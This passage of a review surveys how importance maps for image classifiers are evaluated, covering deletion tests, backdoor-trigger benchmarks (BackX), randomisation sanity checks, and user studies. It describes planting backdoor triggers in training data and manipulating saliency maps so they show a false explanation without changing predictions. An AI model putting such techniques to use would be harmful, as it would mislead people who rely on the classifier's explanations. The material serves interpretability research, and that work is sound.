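Guided IG, Blur-IG and IDG are all variants of integrated gradients. When the ranking ignores signs, Reveal-IG's large lead in the first row disappears on ResNet-50 and shrinks to 0.011 on the transformer, which is within the margin of error. Murphy and Shrestha conclude that Reveal-IG's main advantage is assigning signs better.

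When only positive scores count, Blur-IG falls from 0.199 to 0.085 on ResNet-50, and SmoothGrad falls from 0.165 to 0.020. This comparison of signs is fair to methods such as Blur-IG, whose negative scores are meant to be evidence against the class, but less fair to SmoothGrad, because a negative derivative need not be such evidence. The Sensitivity-n results are also low for every method. A perfect score would be 1, so even Reveal-IG's scores are weak predictors of the effect of removing a random set of pixels.

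Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, reports larger gains but compares against fewer methods. The method sends the signal from each channel of the last layer back to the pixels, with small corrections trained so that the resulting images together reproduce the photograph. It then combines these images using the classifier's weights for one class. A pixel's importance score is the Euclidean length of its three colour values in the combined image.

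Shu compared these maps with Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM, which all weight the feature maps of a late layer. The classifier was ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional network, and the photographs came from a bird dataset and a pet dataset.

| Test | Birds: Shu's method | Birds: best other method | Pets: Shu's method | Pets: best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (low is good) | 0.164 | 0.409 | 0.384 | 0.571 |
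| Insertion (high is good) | 0.762 | 0.628 | 0.817 | 0.746 |
| Highest score falls on the animal | 0.888 | 0.705 | 0.460 | 0.409 |
| Overlap with the animal's outline | 0.319 | 0.576 | 0.428 | 0.470 |

Score-CAM scored best on overlap in both collections, and Shu's method scored worst of the four on the birds. Shu explains that the new maps concentrate on small details, which may be enough for the classifier even though they don't cover the whole animal. This explanation is plausible, and it's another reason not to use overlap to test faithfulness.

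The deletion and insertion results are hard to interpret, despite their size. The three competitors use the network's last layer, which has only 7 by 7 positions, so they can't separate a bird's beak from the rest of its head. A comparison with integrated gradients or occlusion would show whether the new method is better than others that also work at a finer scale. The large gain in deletion could also come partly from deleting scattered pixels, which makes the image look unnatural, as Cohen and colleagues suspect for SmoothGrad.

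### Scores that resemble the test

Deletion and insertion depend only on the order of the pixels, so one can search directly for the best-scoring order, which in the running example means trying six. *Learn to Rank* (2026) does something similar for photographs by training importance scores on a smooth approximation of the deletion and insertion tests. Good results are then evidence that the training worked, but not independent evidence that deletion and insertion were the right goals. *Hidden Monotonicity* has a milder version of this problem, since it uses pixel flipping and two localisation measures to choose the layer and formula for each method.

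Methods that were not trained on the test can still have an advantage if they work in a similar way. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) warns that this may apply to LIME, which also runs the classifier on altered copies of the input. SEAMS, which searches for sufficient pixels, has the highest insertion scores in Trędowicz and colleagues' comparison. When Murphy and Shrestha applied their method to three tables of data, KernelSHAP and feature ablation, which both replace inputs and observe the output, had the best comprehensiveness on two of the tables. Murphy and Shrestha note that such tests favour methods defined by replacing features.

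The choice of fill can create the same advantage. With mid-grey instead of black, only *c* matters, and the deletion score is 0.977 for the order *a*, *b*, *c* and 0.957 for *c*, *a*, *b*. The derivative's order now beats that of integrated gradients with a black baseline. But integrated gradients with a mid-grey baseline also rank *c* first and do as well as the derivative, so integrated gradients score better here when their baseline matches the fill.

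Such a match is acceptable if the question is about that particular change. Someone who wants to know how turning parts of a photograph grey affects the prediction needs a method that measures this, and the deletion test can confirm that the method works. A map that clearly beats random rankings and an edge detector identifies pixels whose replacement affects the classifier, which a test of overlap with the object can't establish.

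## Experiments where the right answer is known or the model is altered

Deletion tests work on any photograph, but their results depend on what replaces the deleted pixels, and nobody knows the correct scores. Researchers can avoid both problems by building test cases in which they know which pixels decide the class, and checking whether the map highlights those pixels. They can also alter the classifier and check whether the map changes with it.

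### Building in the answer

In 2019, Yang and Kim made composite pictures of objects and scenes. If one classifier learns to name the object and another learns to name the scene, the object's pixels should score higher for the first classifier than for the second. We know which score should be higher, but not how high either should be.

Another approach is to add a mark that correlates with the label, as Zhou and colleagues did in 2022. How much this reveals about the classifier depends on how well the rest of the picture predicts the label. Suppose there are two classes, the mark always matches the label, and everything else in the picture is unrelated to the label. A classifier that is right 95% of the time on new images must be using the mark. But if the picture shows a dog and the label is "dog", the classifier could be using the dog, the mark or both, and we can't tell which from its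 accuracy.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) made grids of images in which some cells cannot affect the output, so any score other than 0 in those cells is an error. In the earlier examples, Grad-CAM gave the ignored pixel *d* a score of 0.5, and RISE gave it 0.716. But the grids don't show how the score should be divided among the pixels that do matter.

FunnyBirds (2023) is a collection of computer-generated birds with removable parts. A researcher can draw the same bird without its beak, instead of covering the beak with a grey square or a blur, and see how much the output changes. If the beak and the tail are each enough to identify the species, duplicated evidence is still a problem, as with pixels *a* and *b*.

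### BackX: a classifier with a planted trigger

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a pattern, called a trigger, to some of the training images and changes their labels to a target class. The trained classifier classifies ordinary images normally but outputs the target class when the trigger is present. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) use such classifiers to test importance scores in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, and call their test BackX.

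The goal was a test that leaves the classifier fixed, uses realistic images, has a checkable answer and detects small errors in the scores. Earlier tests lack at least one of these properties. ROAR, for example, replaces the classifier. In the computer-generated scenes that Arras and colleagues used, objects cast shadows, so a classifier can get information about an object from pixels outside it.

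For their main experiments, Yang and colleagues blended a half-transparent watermark into 10% of the training images. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and ImageNet.

| Collection | Accuracy on clean images, without and with the backdoor | Triggered images assigned to the target class, without and with the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.3%, 92.8% | 0.8%, 100% |
| Traffic signs | 97.3%, 97.0% | 0.1%, 100% |
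| ImageNet | 72.4%, 71.7% | 0.0%, 99.8% |

The trigger therefore decides the class almost every time, at little cost to ordinary accuracy. To test a map, a program takes the pixels with the highest scores for the target class and replaces them with the pixels of the same image without the trigger:

x̂ = x̃ · (1 − S) + x · S

Here x̃ is the triggered image, x is the clean one, and S is 1 at the selected pixels and 0 elsewhere. If the map is right, this removes the trigger and restores the original prediction.

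Yang and colleagues use three kinds of measure. The attack success rate is the share of repaired images that the classifier still assigns to the target class, so lower is better. Trigger recall is the share of the trigger's pixels that the map selected. The third measure is how much of the trigger's effect on the output remains:

[ f(x̂) − f(x) ] / [ f(x̃) − f(x) ]

They also measure how far the output for the true class recovers, to guard against scores that pick out pixels whose replacement disrupts the target class without restoring the right answer.

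We can try this on the three-pixel classifier. The clean image has only *c* lit, which gives a logit of −2. The trigger turns on *a* and *b*, which raises the logit to 4. The map may select two pixels.

| Selected pixels | Trigger recall | Logit after repair | Share of the trigger's effect that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b* | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| *a* and *c* | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |

Integrated gradients with a black baseline score the pixels 3, 3 and 2, so they select *a* and *b*. The derivative scores them 0, 0 and 2, so it selects *c* and, after breaking a tie, one of the others. A search for the best two pixels to keep would also correctly select the pair in the second row. BackX, like the deletion score, favours necessary regions.

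Another weakness of trigger recall is that it assumes the classifier uses the whole trigger. A network could learn to respond to only one corner of the watermark, and a map that highlighted just that corner would be correct but have low recall. The attack success rate handles this case better, because replacing that corner would stop the attack.

### What BackX found

The test covered nine methods in three groups. The first group was Grad-CAM and FullGrad, which both produce enlarged coarse maps. FullGrad also adds the derivatives with respect to the network's biases. The second group was the plain derivative, SmoothGrad and Guided Grad-CAM. The third was integrated gradients and three variants with other baselines or paths. Yang and colleagues left out occlusion, masks, LIME and SHAP because they consider them unreliable and slow. They also left out relevance propagation because it violates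 some of the axioms.

The paper plots each method's scores as curves without listing the values, so the findings are mostly about how the methods rank. The second and third groups generally did better than the coarse maps. Derivative-based methods did best on CIFAR-10 and integration methods did best on traffic signs. Integration methods were more consistent across the three collections. SmoothGrad and AGI, a variant that uses adversarial examples as baselines, were the best at locating important pixels. Guided Grad-CAM did much better than Grad-CAM, which is unsurprising because a watermark has fine detail that a coarse map can't capture.

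The position of the integration methods is less certain than the curves suggest, because the paper's main text says they explained logits in the final comparison, while its appendix says they explained probabilities. The paper itself shows that this choice affects the result.

Yang and colleagues also used a second attack, whose triggers are invisible and different for each image. Grad-CAM and FullGrad were competitive with the finer methods on these triggers. But on ImageNet, replacing randomly chosen pixels easily undid the triggers, so the researchers dropped that dataset from the comparison. In another experiment, they made the watermark more visible, but the methods did not locate it any better.

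### Signs, logits and probabilities in BackX

On all three collections, the three derivative-based methods located the trigger better when their scores were taken as absolute values. A dark trigger pixel can support the class and still have a negative derivative. Taking absolute values made little difference to Grad-CAM. Integration methods depended less on absolute values in collections with darker images, which Yang and colleagues attribute to those images being closer to the baseline.

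The comparison between explaining logits and explaining probabilities is harder to interpret. Derivative-based and integration methods had higher trigger recall with logits, while coarse maps did better with probabilities. For derivative-based methods, the attack success rate sometimes favoured logits and sometimes probabilities. The differences were smaller for datasets with more classes.

The two outputs measure different things, which is why the result for recall seems to conflict with the mathematical case against logits. Suppose there are two classes, the target and the true class. Brightening one trigger pixel raises the target's logit at a rate of 3 and leaves the true class's logit unchanged. Brightening one pixel on the real object raises the true class's logit at a rate of 4 and leaves the target's unchanged.

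| Output explained | Trigger pixel | Object pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of the target class | 3 | 0 |
| Log-odds of the target class | 3 | −4 |

The derivatives of the probability are those of the log-odds multiplied by a positive number that is the same for every pixel. If we take absolute values, as BackX does for these methods, the object pixel ranks first. That ranking is correct for the probability, because the object is the evidence against the target class, but BackX counts it as an error because only the trigger is supposed to matter. A test that counts only trigger pixels as correct therefore favours logits when a second object in the picture supports another class.

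The classifier is also nearly certain about triggered images, so rounding may have made some of the probability derivatives inaccurate, as it probably did for the axolotl. BackX shows that logits locate the trigger well in these networks, but adding the same term to every logit could change that result without changing any probability. Yang and colleagues did not test log-odds. The closest output they tried contrasts the class with the others, and it did about as well as their preferred setup for FullGrad and the integration methods.

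### Classifiers trained on logical rules

Planted triggers test whether a method can find a single strong cue. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) instead examines how cues combine. The inputs are short sequences of numbers, not photographs, and each label follows a known rule built from AND, OR and XOR (exactly one input is on). Every sequence also includes inputs that the rule ignores.

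They tested 14 methods on small convolutional networks and transformers. About three quarters of the original networks reached 100% accuracy, and the main results use only those. The table shows how often six of the methods scored an input that the rule needs lower than at least one ignored input.

| Method | Sequences with at least one such error | Relevant inputs ranked too low |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 26.4% | 21.5% |
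| Guided Grad-CAM | 27.6% | 22.1% |
| Deconvolution | 31.9% | 25.1% |
| KernelSHAP | 45.2% | 35.8% |
| Relevance propagation | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 46.5% | 38.9% |

The first column counts only the inputs in a smallest set that determines the answer, and the second counts every input that carries relevant information. Every method made errors in every logical scenario, even though Schwenke and Atzmueller chose the treatment of negative scores that gave each method the fewest errors.

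Every method had trouble with XOR, and a small example shows why. Suppose two inputs are both on, and the baseline has both off. XOR outputs 0 in both cases, so complete scores must add up to 0. Turning on the first input changes the output by +1, and turning on the second then changes it by −1. Averaged over the two orders, each input gets a Shapley value of 0, the same as an input that the rule ignores, even though the output depends on both. Schwenke and Atzmueller recommend scores for pairs of inputs, which can represent such an interaction.

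Some of the errors may come from the networks rather than the methods. Integrated gradients give 0 to any input that has no effect on the output, so if an input the rule doesn't use scores higher than that, the network's output must depend on it somewhat. Schwenke and Atzmueller accept that this is likely, since a network can get every answer right while its logits still vary slightly with irrelevant inputs. They argue that a good method should still rank the needed inputs first. That is reasonable if the scores are meant to reveal the rule, but scores meant to describe the network should include the small dependence too.

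They also checked whether scores can be compared between sequences. They averaged the scores each value received at each position, used the averages as weights in a simple classifier, and compared its answers with the network's. The classifier built from integrated gradients, the best method in the table, agreed with the network only 50.1% of the time, compared with 67.0% for Grad-CAM. A method can therefore rank inputs well within one sequence and still give scores that are hard to compare between sequences.

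The experiments confirmed the problem with retraining that ROAD addresses, since the pattern of hidden inputs apparently revealed part of the answer. Schwenke and Atzmueller hid every input that scored no higher than the highest-scoring ignored input, then trained new networks on the rest. These networks were often more accurate than the remaining inputs could justify under the rule. The gap averaged 22.3 percentage points for integrated gradients and 52.2 for Grad-CAM. Allowing for educated guesses about the hidden inputs reduced the gaps to 14.0 and 20.8 points.

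### Randomising the weights or the labels

The second kind of experiment alters the model and doesn't require a known answer. If a map describes what a classifier has learned, it should change when someone destroys that learning. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* presents two tests based on this idea.

The first test replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting at the layer nearest the output and continuing down until the whole network is random. It recomputes the map after each step and compares it with the original. A variation randomises each layer in turn while the others keep their trained weights. The second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. That network has learned nothing that applies to new images. If the map of a CT scan looks the same for a network trained on shuffled diagnoses as for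 one trained on the real ones, it can't explain the link between the scan and the diagnosis.

The researchers applied the tests to Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and to smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and clothing. The maps from the plain derivative and Grad-CAM changed substantially under both tests, so these methods passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed, no matter how many layers were random. With shuffled labels, guided backpropagation's maps changed visibly, but they still assigned positive scores across most of the digit and could have misled someone judging by eye.

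For integrated gradients and for the derivative multiplied by the pixel value, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. But the magnitudes stayed similar, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized.

The multiplication by the pixel value explains this. Suppose half of an image is black, with value 0, and the derivatives are random numbers with random signs. Every black pixel scores 0, whatever the weights are. If we rank the pixels by magnitude, the lit pixels always rank above the black ones, so two maps from unrelated random networks have a rank correlation of 6/7, or about 0.86, entirely because they share the same image. If we keep the signs, the expected correlation is 0.

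Untrained networks can also produce recognisable pictures without this multiplication. In a network with one layer of 3 by 3 filters, a pixel's derivative depends only on the weights and on which of the nine ReLUs around it are on. In an area of even colour, the same ReLUs are on everywhere, so every pixel gets the same derivative. The pattern changes at an edge, and so does the derivative. The map therefore shows edges even if the weights are random, and people who see the edges of a bird may believe they show why the network chose the label "bird".

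Passing these tests is weak evidence in a method's favour. A program that seeded a random number generator with the network's weights and returned the noise as its map would pass, because any change to the weights would change the map completely. The plain derivative also passes, even though it gives 0 to the two pixels with the most evidence in the fully lit three-pixel image.

### Objections to the randomisation tests

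Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the failures may be due to the images. When a picture shows a handwritten digit on a blank background, the trained network uses the digit, and an untrained network may also respond to it because nothing else is there. The two networks' maps then look alike even if the method is sound. Many ImageNet photographs have the same problem because they show one object near the centre.

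In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder, because it influences both the trained network and the images used for the test. Yona and Greenfeld propose averaging the change in the map over several tasks *t* that image *x* could belong to:

Σ_t P(t | x) · [ E(f_t, x) − E(f_0, x) ]

Here f_t is the network trained on task *t*, f_0 is an untrained network, and E is the map for the image.

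They then built tasks in which a trained network should rely on different parts of the image than an untrained one. In one, they removed the bottom half of some digits, and the network had to tell whether an image was complete. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to a picture of a digit. One network learned to identify the added shape and another learned to identify the digit, each with 99% accuracy. They also paired small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only one photograph in each pair determine the label.

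Guided backpropagation and the plain derivative both passed in these cases. Both highlighted the rectangle for one network and the digit for the other, and in the pairs both highlighted only the espresso once the network had learned the task. Yona and Greenfeld show example maps without measuring how often this happens, but the examples are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the weights. The results on logical rules also suggest it is false, since Guided Grad-CAM and deconvolution were among the better methods.

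The original failures still matter to someone looking at an ordinary photograph. If an untrained network would have produced the same map, the map is no evidence of what the trained network learned. This holds even if the map highlights the right object, since an edge detector would also highlight the digit.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises tests that randomise a classifier's layers in order, starting at the output. When only the top layer is random, all the feature maps below it are unchanged. A Grad-CAM map is then a new mixture of the same feature maps, and places where many of them are active can stay bright in any mixture. Some similarity to the original map is therefore correct at this stage, because most of the classifier is still the same.

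The result can also depend on how one measures similarity. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM passes the test when similarity is measured by rank correlation. But its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of guided backpropagation, which fails, when measured by structural similarity. This measure compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the randomisation test to a new kind of transformer and finds more similarity by Pearson correlation, which uses the sizes of the scores, than by rank correlation.

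Sankaran got a middling result when he ran the test on a ResNet-18 and a photograph of a cockatoo, using the absolute values of integrated gradients. The rank correlation with the original map was 0.55 after he randomised the last block of layers and 0.51 after he randomised all the convolutional layers. He reads this as a drop, because the bird was no longer visible in the map. But a correlation of about 0.5 is still substantial when the network has lost nearly everything it learned. The factor x − x′ probably accounts for much of it, since pixels close to the baseline colour score low whatever the weights are.

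A fixed passing threshold is therefore hard to defend. A more informative test compares each method's similarity with the similarity the image alone would produce, which was 0.86 in the half-black example and 0 once the signs were included.

### Shifting every pixel by a constant

Randomisation tests check whether the map changes when the classifier's behaviour changes. The reverse test alters the classifier without changing its predictions, so the map should stay the same. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network on handwritten digits whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel value and adjusted the biases in the first layer to cancel the change. If a unit computes *w* · *x* + *b* and the images shift by *m*, the new bias is *b* − *w* · *m*. The original and adjusted networks have the same weights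 and derivatives, and give the same output for every digit.

The table shows what happens if we do the same to the fully lit three-pixel image. White pixels then have the value 0 and black ones −1.

| Method | Scores with values from 0 to 1 | Scores with values from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 2 |
| Derivative times pixel value | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | 3, 3, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
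| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 3, 3, 2 | 3, 3, 2 |

Kindermans and colleagues found the same pattern with digits. The maps from the derivative and guided backpropagation stayed identical, while those from relevance propagation and the derivative times the pixel value changed. Integrated gradients maps changed when the baseline was all zeros but not when it was the darkest value in the data. SmoothGrad was as stable as whichever method it averaged.

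They then used this weakness to create a false explanation. When a pixel's score is its derivative times its value, one can calculate the shift that gives a desired score. For example, if a pixel has derivative 2 and value 0.5 and the desired score is 0.8, its value must become 0.4, so the shift is −0.1. They chose a shift for every pixel this way, limiting each to 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible, and made the map for a digit show a hand-drawn cat. The network's predictions did not change. The cat also appeared in the maps from integrated gradients, whether the baseline was all zeros or plain black.

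For integrated gradients, the problem is more with the baseline than with the method. A baseline of zeros is a black image before the shift and a white one after it, so the two maps compare the digit with different things. If we apply the same shift to the baseline, the scores don't change, even when the shift is shaped like a cat. The derivative times the pixel value has no baseline to adjust, so the objection applies to it in full. Kindermans and colleagues suggest standardising the data to undo such shifts, but they note that this won't protect against every transformation.

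Software often subtracts the average colour from a photograph before passing it to the network. A baseline of zeros then represents that average colour, a kind of grey, so someone who believes the baseline is black will misread the map even if no attacker is involved.

### Small edits to the image

Maps can also change when the classifier stays the same and the image barely changes. Suppose *c* in the three-pixel image is white, and we brighten both *a* and *b* from 0.495 to 0.505. The difference is less than three levels on a screen with 256 brightness levels.

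| | Brightness 0.495 | Brightness 0.505 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 3.94 | 4.00 |
| Class probability | 0.981 | 0.982 |
| Derivative for *a*, *b*, *c* | 6, 6, 2 | 0, 0, 2 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 2.97, 2.97, 2 | 3, 3, 2 |

The derivative's ranking reverses because *a* + *b* passes 1, where the ReLU switches. Integrated gradients hardly change, because they add up derivatives over the whole path from a black image.

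A deep network has very many such switching points, and an attacker can search for a small edit to the image that crosses many of them without changing the prediction. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* cites work by Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, who deliberately manipulated saliency maps. Dombrowski and colleagues reported in 2019 that nearly imperceptible changes to the image are enough to manipulate a map.

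A fragile map can still be correct. Both sets of derivatives in the table accurately describe the effect of a tiny change in brightness. But they are a poor basis for explaining the prediction, because people expect two photographs that look the same, and get the same label with the same confidence, to have the same explanation. A fragile map is also unsuitable as evidence when the person who supplied the image has a reason to mislead.

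### From built cases to ordinary classifiers

A method's failure on a constructed test is a better guide to its performance on ordinary classifiers than its success is. A trigger that changes the prediction in 99.8% of images is about as strong as evidence can be, so a method that can't find it is unlikely to find weaker evidence of the same size and shape. Finding the trigger shows that a method can locate one decisive pattern, but an ordinary classifier usually combines many weaker cues, some of which duplicate each other. The test provides little evidence of how well the method would divide the score among those cues.

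The ranking of methods varies even among test cases built to have a known answer. In BackX, it differed between CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, and the results for Grad-CAM, FullGrad and the plain derivative also varied with the network architecture. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a backdoor can create unusual features in a network's hidden layers, but they leave the effect on importance scores for later work. This matters most for Grad-CAM, which uses those layers directly.

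Schwenke and Atzmueller argue that XOR, the hardest case for the methods, is probably uncommon in photographs. They reason that recognizing an object class mostly requires AND and OR, since objects combine parts that can each appear in several forms, and that one object rarely rules out another. They did not test this on images, and the cockatoo whose white body supported "white wolf" shows that evidence for one class can count against another.

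Tests with a known, built-in answer are most relevant when they resemble the real problem. Someone who worries that a classifier depends on a watermark or a printed label can add such a mark to some of their own training images, retrain the same kind of network, and see which scoring methods highlight the mark. The result applies to a network with different weights, but the architecture, the photographs and the type of cue are the same.

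## Studies with people, and findings from classifiers in use

Researchers can plant a watermark to test whether an importance map finds the decisive pixels, but this doesn't show whether people can use the map. To test that, they give people a task, such as predicting a classifier's answer or judging whether it is right, and compare those who see maps with those who don't. These studies measure a map's usefulness, not its faithfulness to the classifier. A faithful map is useless if people can't read it, and a map that doesn't depend on the classifier may still help someone recognise what is in a photograph.

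### Predicting the classifier's answer

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants saw 12 similar training photographs with the network's results: six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms. Half of the participants also saw relevance propagation maps for these 12 examples, but nobody saw a map for the photograph whose result they were predicting.

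Participants with maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without. The difference is less than one photograph in 14 and was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). Always answering "yes" would have scored 71%, better than either group, because the network classified 10 of the 14 photographs as containing the animal, four of them wrongly. Participants did not know this, and they tended to expect the network to be right. They predicted a correct result 67% of the time, but only 43% of the results were correct.

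The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. When participants with maps listed the features they thought the network used, 84% of those features were things a map could highlight, such as ears or legs. The figure was 55% for participants without maps, who more often mentioned the background or colours. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that maps may distract people from properties such as contrast and lighting, which can affect a network but have no particular location.

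*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) reported an earlier experiment in which the maps gave 50 people almost no help in judging whether a network relied more on the picture or on its caption. The researchers knew roughly which mattered more to each network because the networks had learned from captioned photographs, some with wrong captions. People who studied the maps chose correctly 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

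Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, found that how much maps help depends on the task. They recruited 1,150 people and analysed data from about 240 for each of three tasks, with about 30 in each group. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new photographs without maps. One group never saw maps. A control group saw maps that marked the visually striking parts of each photograph and were made without the classifier.

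In the first task, the classifier had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background. In the second, it distinguished two plant families by their leaves, which the researchers had chosen so that shape would not reveal the family. In the third, an ImageNet network often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions in the last round.

| Maps shown during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
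|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Control | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Derivative | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| Derivative times pixel value | 67.9 | 79.5 | 62.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Occlusion | 78.1 | 82.9 | 55.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |

Over the three rounds, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no maps for the huskies and wolves. For the leaves, the significant improvements came from the derivative, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. The results likely differed because a coarse blob is enough to point out snow, but not the veins and edges of a leaf. No method helped with the foxes.

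Colin and colleagues suggest that maps fail on the fox task because they show where the evidence is but not what it is. If the map highlights the ears of both species, people can't learn from it which ear shape the network associates with which species. Maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, which supports this explanation. But there were only three tasks, and other differences between them could also explain the pattern.

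Methods with better deletion scores were not more useful, and the relationship may even have been slightly negative. Deletion could still measure faithfulness, because a method could describe the classifier accurately but produce maps that people learn little from.

### Spotting wrong predictions

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) describes a study in which 320 lay participants saw a photograph, the network's label and its confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Some groups also saw a map from Grad-CAM or from the mask search with a fixed area. Another group saw a map from a program that outlines the most prominent object without using the classifier. The last group saw the three most similar training photographs with the predicted label instead of a map.

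| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet, % correct | Dog breeds, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Mask search map | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Map of the prominent object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1 | 57.2 |

Two thirds of the labels in this test were wrong, half of those because the researchers had altered the photographs to fool the network. A person who rejected every label would therefore have scored about 67%, better than any group did on dog breeds. The mask search maps and the similar photographs made people significantly worse at judging breeds. On the altered photographs of dogs, any added explanation tended to make people accept the wrong label.

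The maps seem more helpful if we leave out the altered photographs and weight the rest by how often each kind occurs in the full collection. On ImageNet, automatically accepting the network's labels above a fixed confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the label and confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and people with maps did 2 to 4 points better than that. But the map of the prominent object gave a similar gain, so the benefit isn't good evidence that people learned something about the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues found that this map made people reject more labels, which helps when the network is wrong.

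They also tested whether localisation scores predict usefulness. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation between a map's localisation score and people's accuracy was between 0.15 and 0.22, depending on which score was used. For the other combinations of method and dataset, it was between −0.12 and 0.07. People often judged the label correctly even when the map missed the object, probably because they could see the object for themselves.

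*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 50 people each, using bird and ImageNet photographs. The researchers usually hid the class names to try to stop participants from relying on what they already knew. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its map and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw maps for four classes and chose the correct class.

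| Grad-CAM results | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions that people believed | 72.4% | 70.8% |
| Wrong predictions that people believed | 67.2% | 55.2% |
| Correct choice out of four, classifier right | 71.2% | 51.2% |
| Correct choice out of four, classifier wrong | 26.4% | 30.0% |

Guessing among four classes would be right 25% of the time, so the maps gave almost no help when the classifier was wrong, which is when users most need it. Kim and colleagues compared their results with guessing instead of with a group that saw no maps, because without class names that group would have had no information to base an answer on. The study therefore doesn't measure how much a map helps someone who also sees the label and the confidence.

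One of their results shows especially clearly that a map can be faithful without being very useful. BagNet is a classifier that adds up evidence for each class from small patches of the image and chooses the class with the highest total. Its map for each class shows exactly that evidence, so the map is faithful by construction. Participants saw four of these maps and only had to find the one with the most evidence to know what BagNet had predicted. On the bird photographs, they succeeded 50.4% of the time when the prediction was right and 30.0% when it was wrong.

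People still liked having explanations, so a preference for maps is poor evidence that the maps help. To give up explanations, participants wanted a classifier that was 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk use such as driving.

### User studies since 2024

The mixed results above are typical of the wider literature. In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) reviewed 68 studies of importance maps, from 52 publications, that measured people's performance rather than their opinions. The maps sometimes helped, but they often had no effect or made people perform worse. They helped less often when people classified images with an AI's help than when people judged the AI or predicted its behavior.

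The benefits also depended on whether the AI was right. In tasks about the AI, maps usually helped only when its prediction was wrong, while in tasks about the image, they usually helped only when it was right. We would expect the second pattern if maps make people more willing to accept the AI's answer. The choice of method had surprisingly little effect, which suggests that users may not notice many of the differences that deletion tests measure. Müller did not exclude studies for being small or badly designed, so some studies that reported no effect may have been too small to detect a real one.

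Most of these studies compare different methods, whose maps differ in both appearance and correctness. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied only correctness. They showed 200 people line charts that a simulated AI classified by whether the line had a small peak or a small dip. A heatmap highlighted part of the line, and the researchers positioned the highlight to overlap the peak or dip by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practised on 20 charts with feedback and then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more.

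| Overlap with the true place | Correct predictions | People who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would get 50% of the answers right. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% overlap than at 100%, but the study could not establish whether it was also lower at 85%. Participants differed widely. With a fully correct heatmap, 23 of the 51 got at least 80% of the answers right, while many of the others stayed near chance. With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody scored above 75%.

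People were poor judges of their own understanding. In the group with 55% overlap, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group's predictions were barely better than guessing. Even among the 23 people who predicted best with a correct heatmap, only 12 could state the rule.

This is stronger evidence than the earlier comparisons of methods that correctness matters to users, and it suggests that a small gain in faithfulness may make no practical difference. But the experiment used line charts, so that people couldn't rely on recognising objects, and a simulated AI that followed one simple rule. A photograph classifier uses many cues at once, and its users can see for themselves what is in the photograph. A shifted highlight is also only one way a map can be wrong.

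Baer and colleagues also describe a study by Kares and colleagues, who compared three methods on ImageNet using people's ratings, people's performance on tasks and automatic scores. The best method varied with the kind of evaluation.

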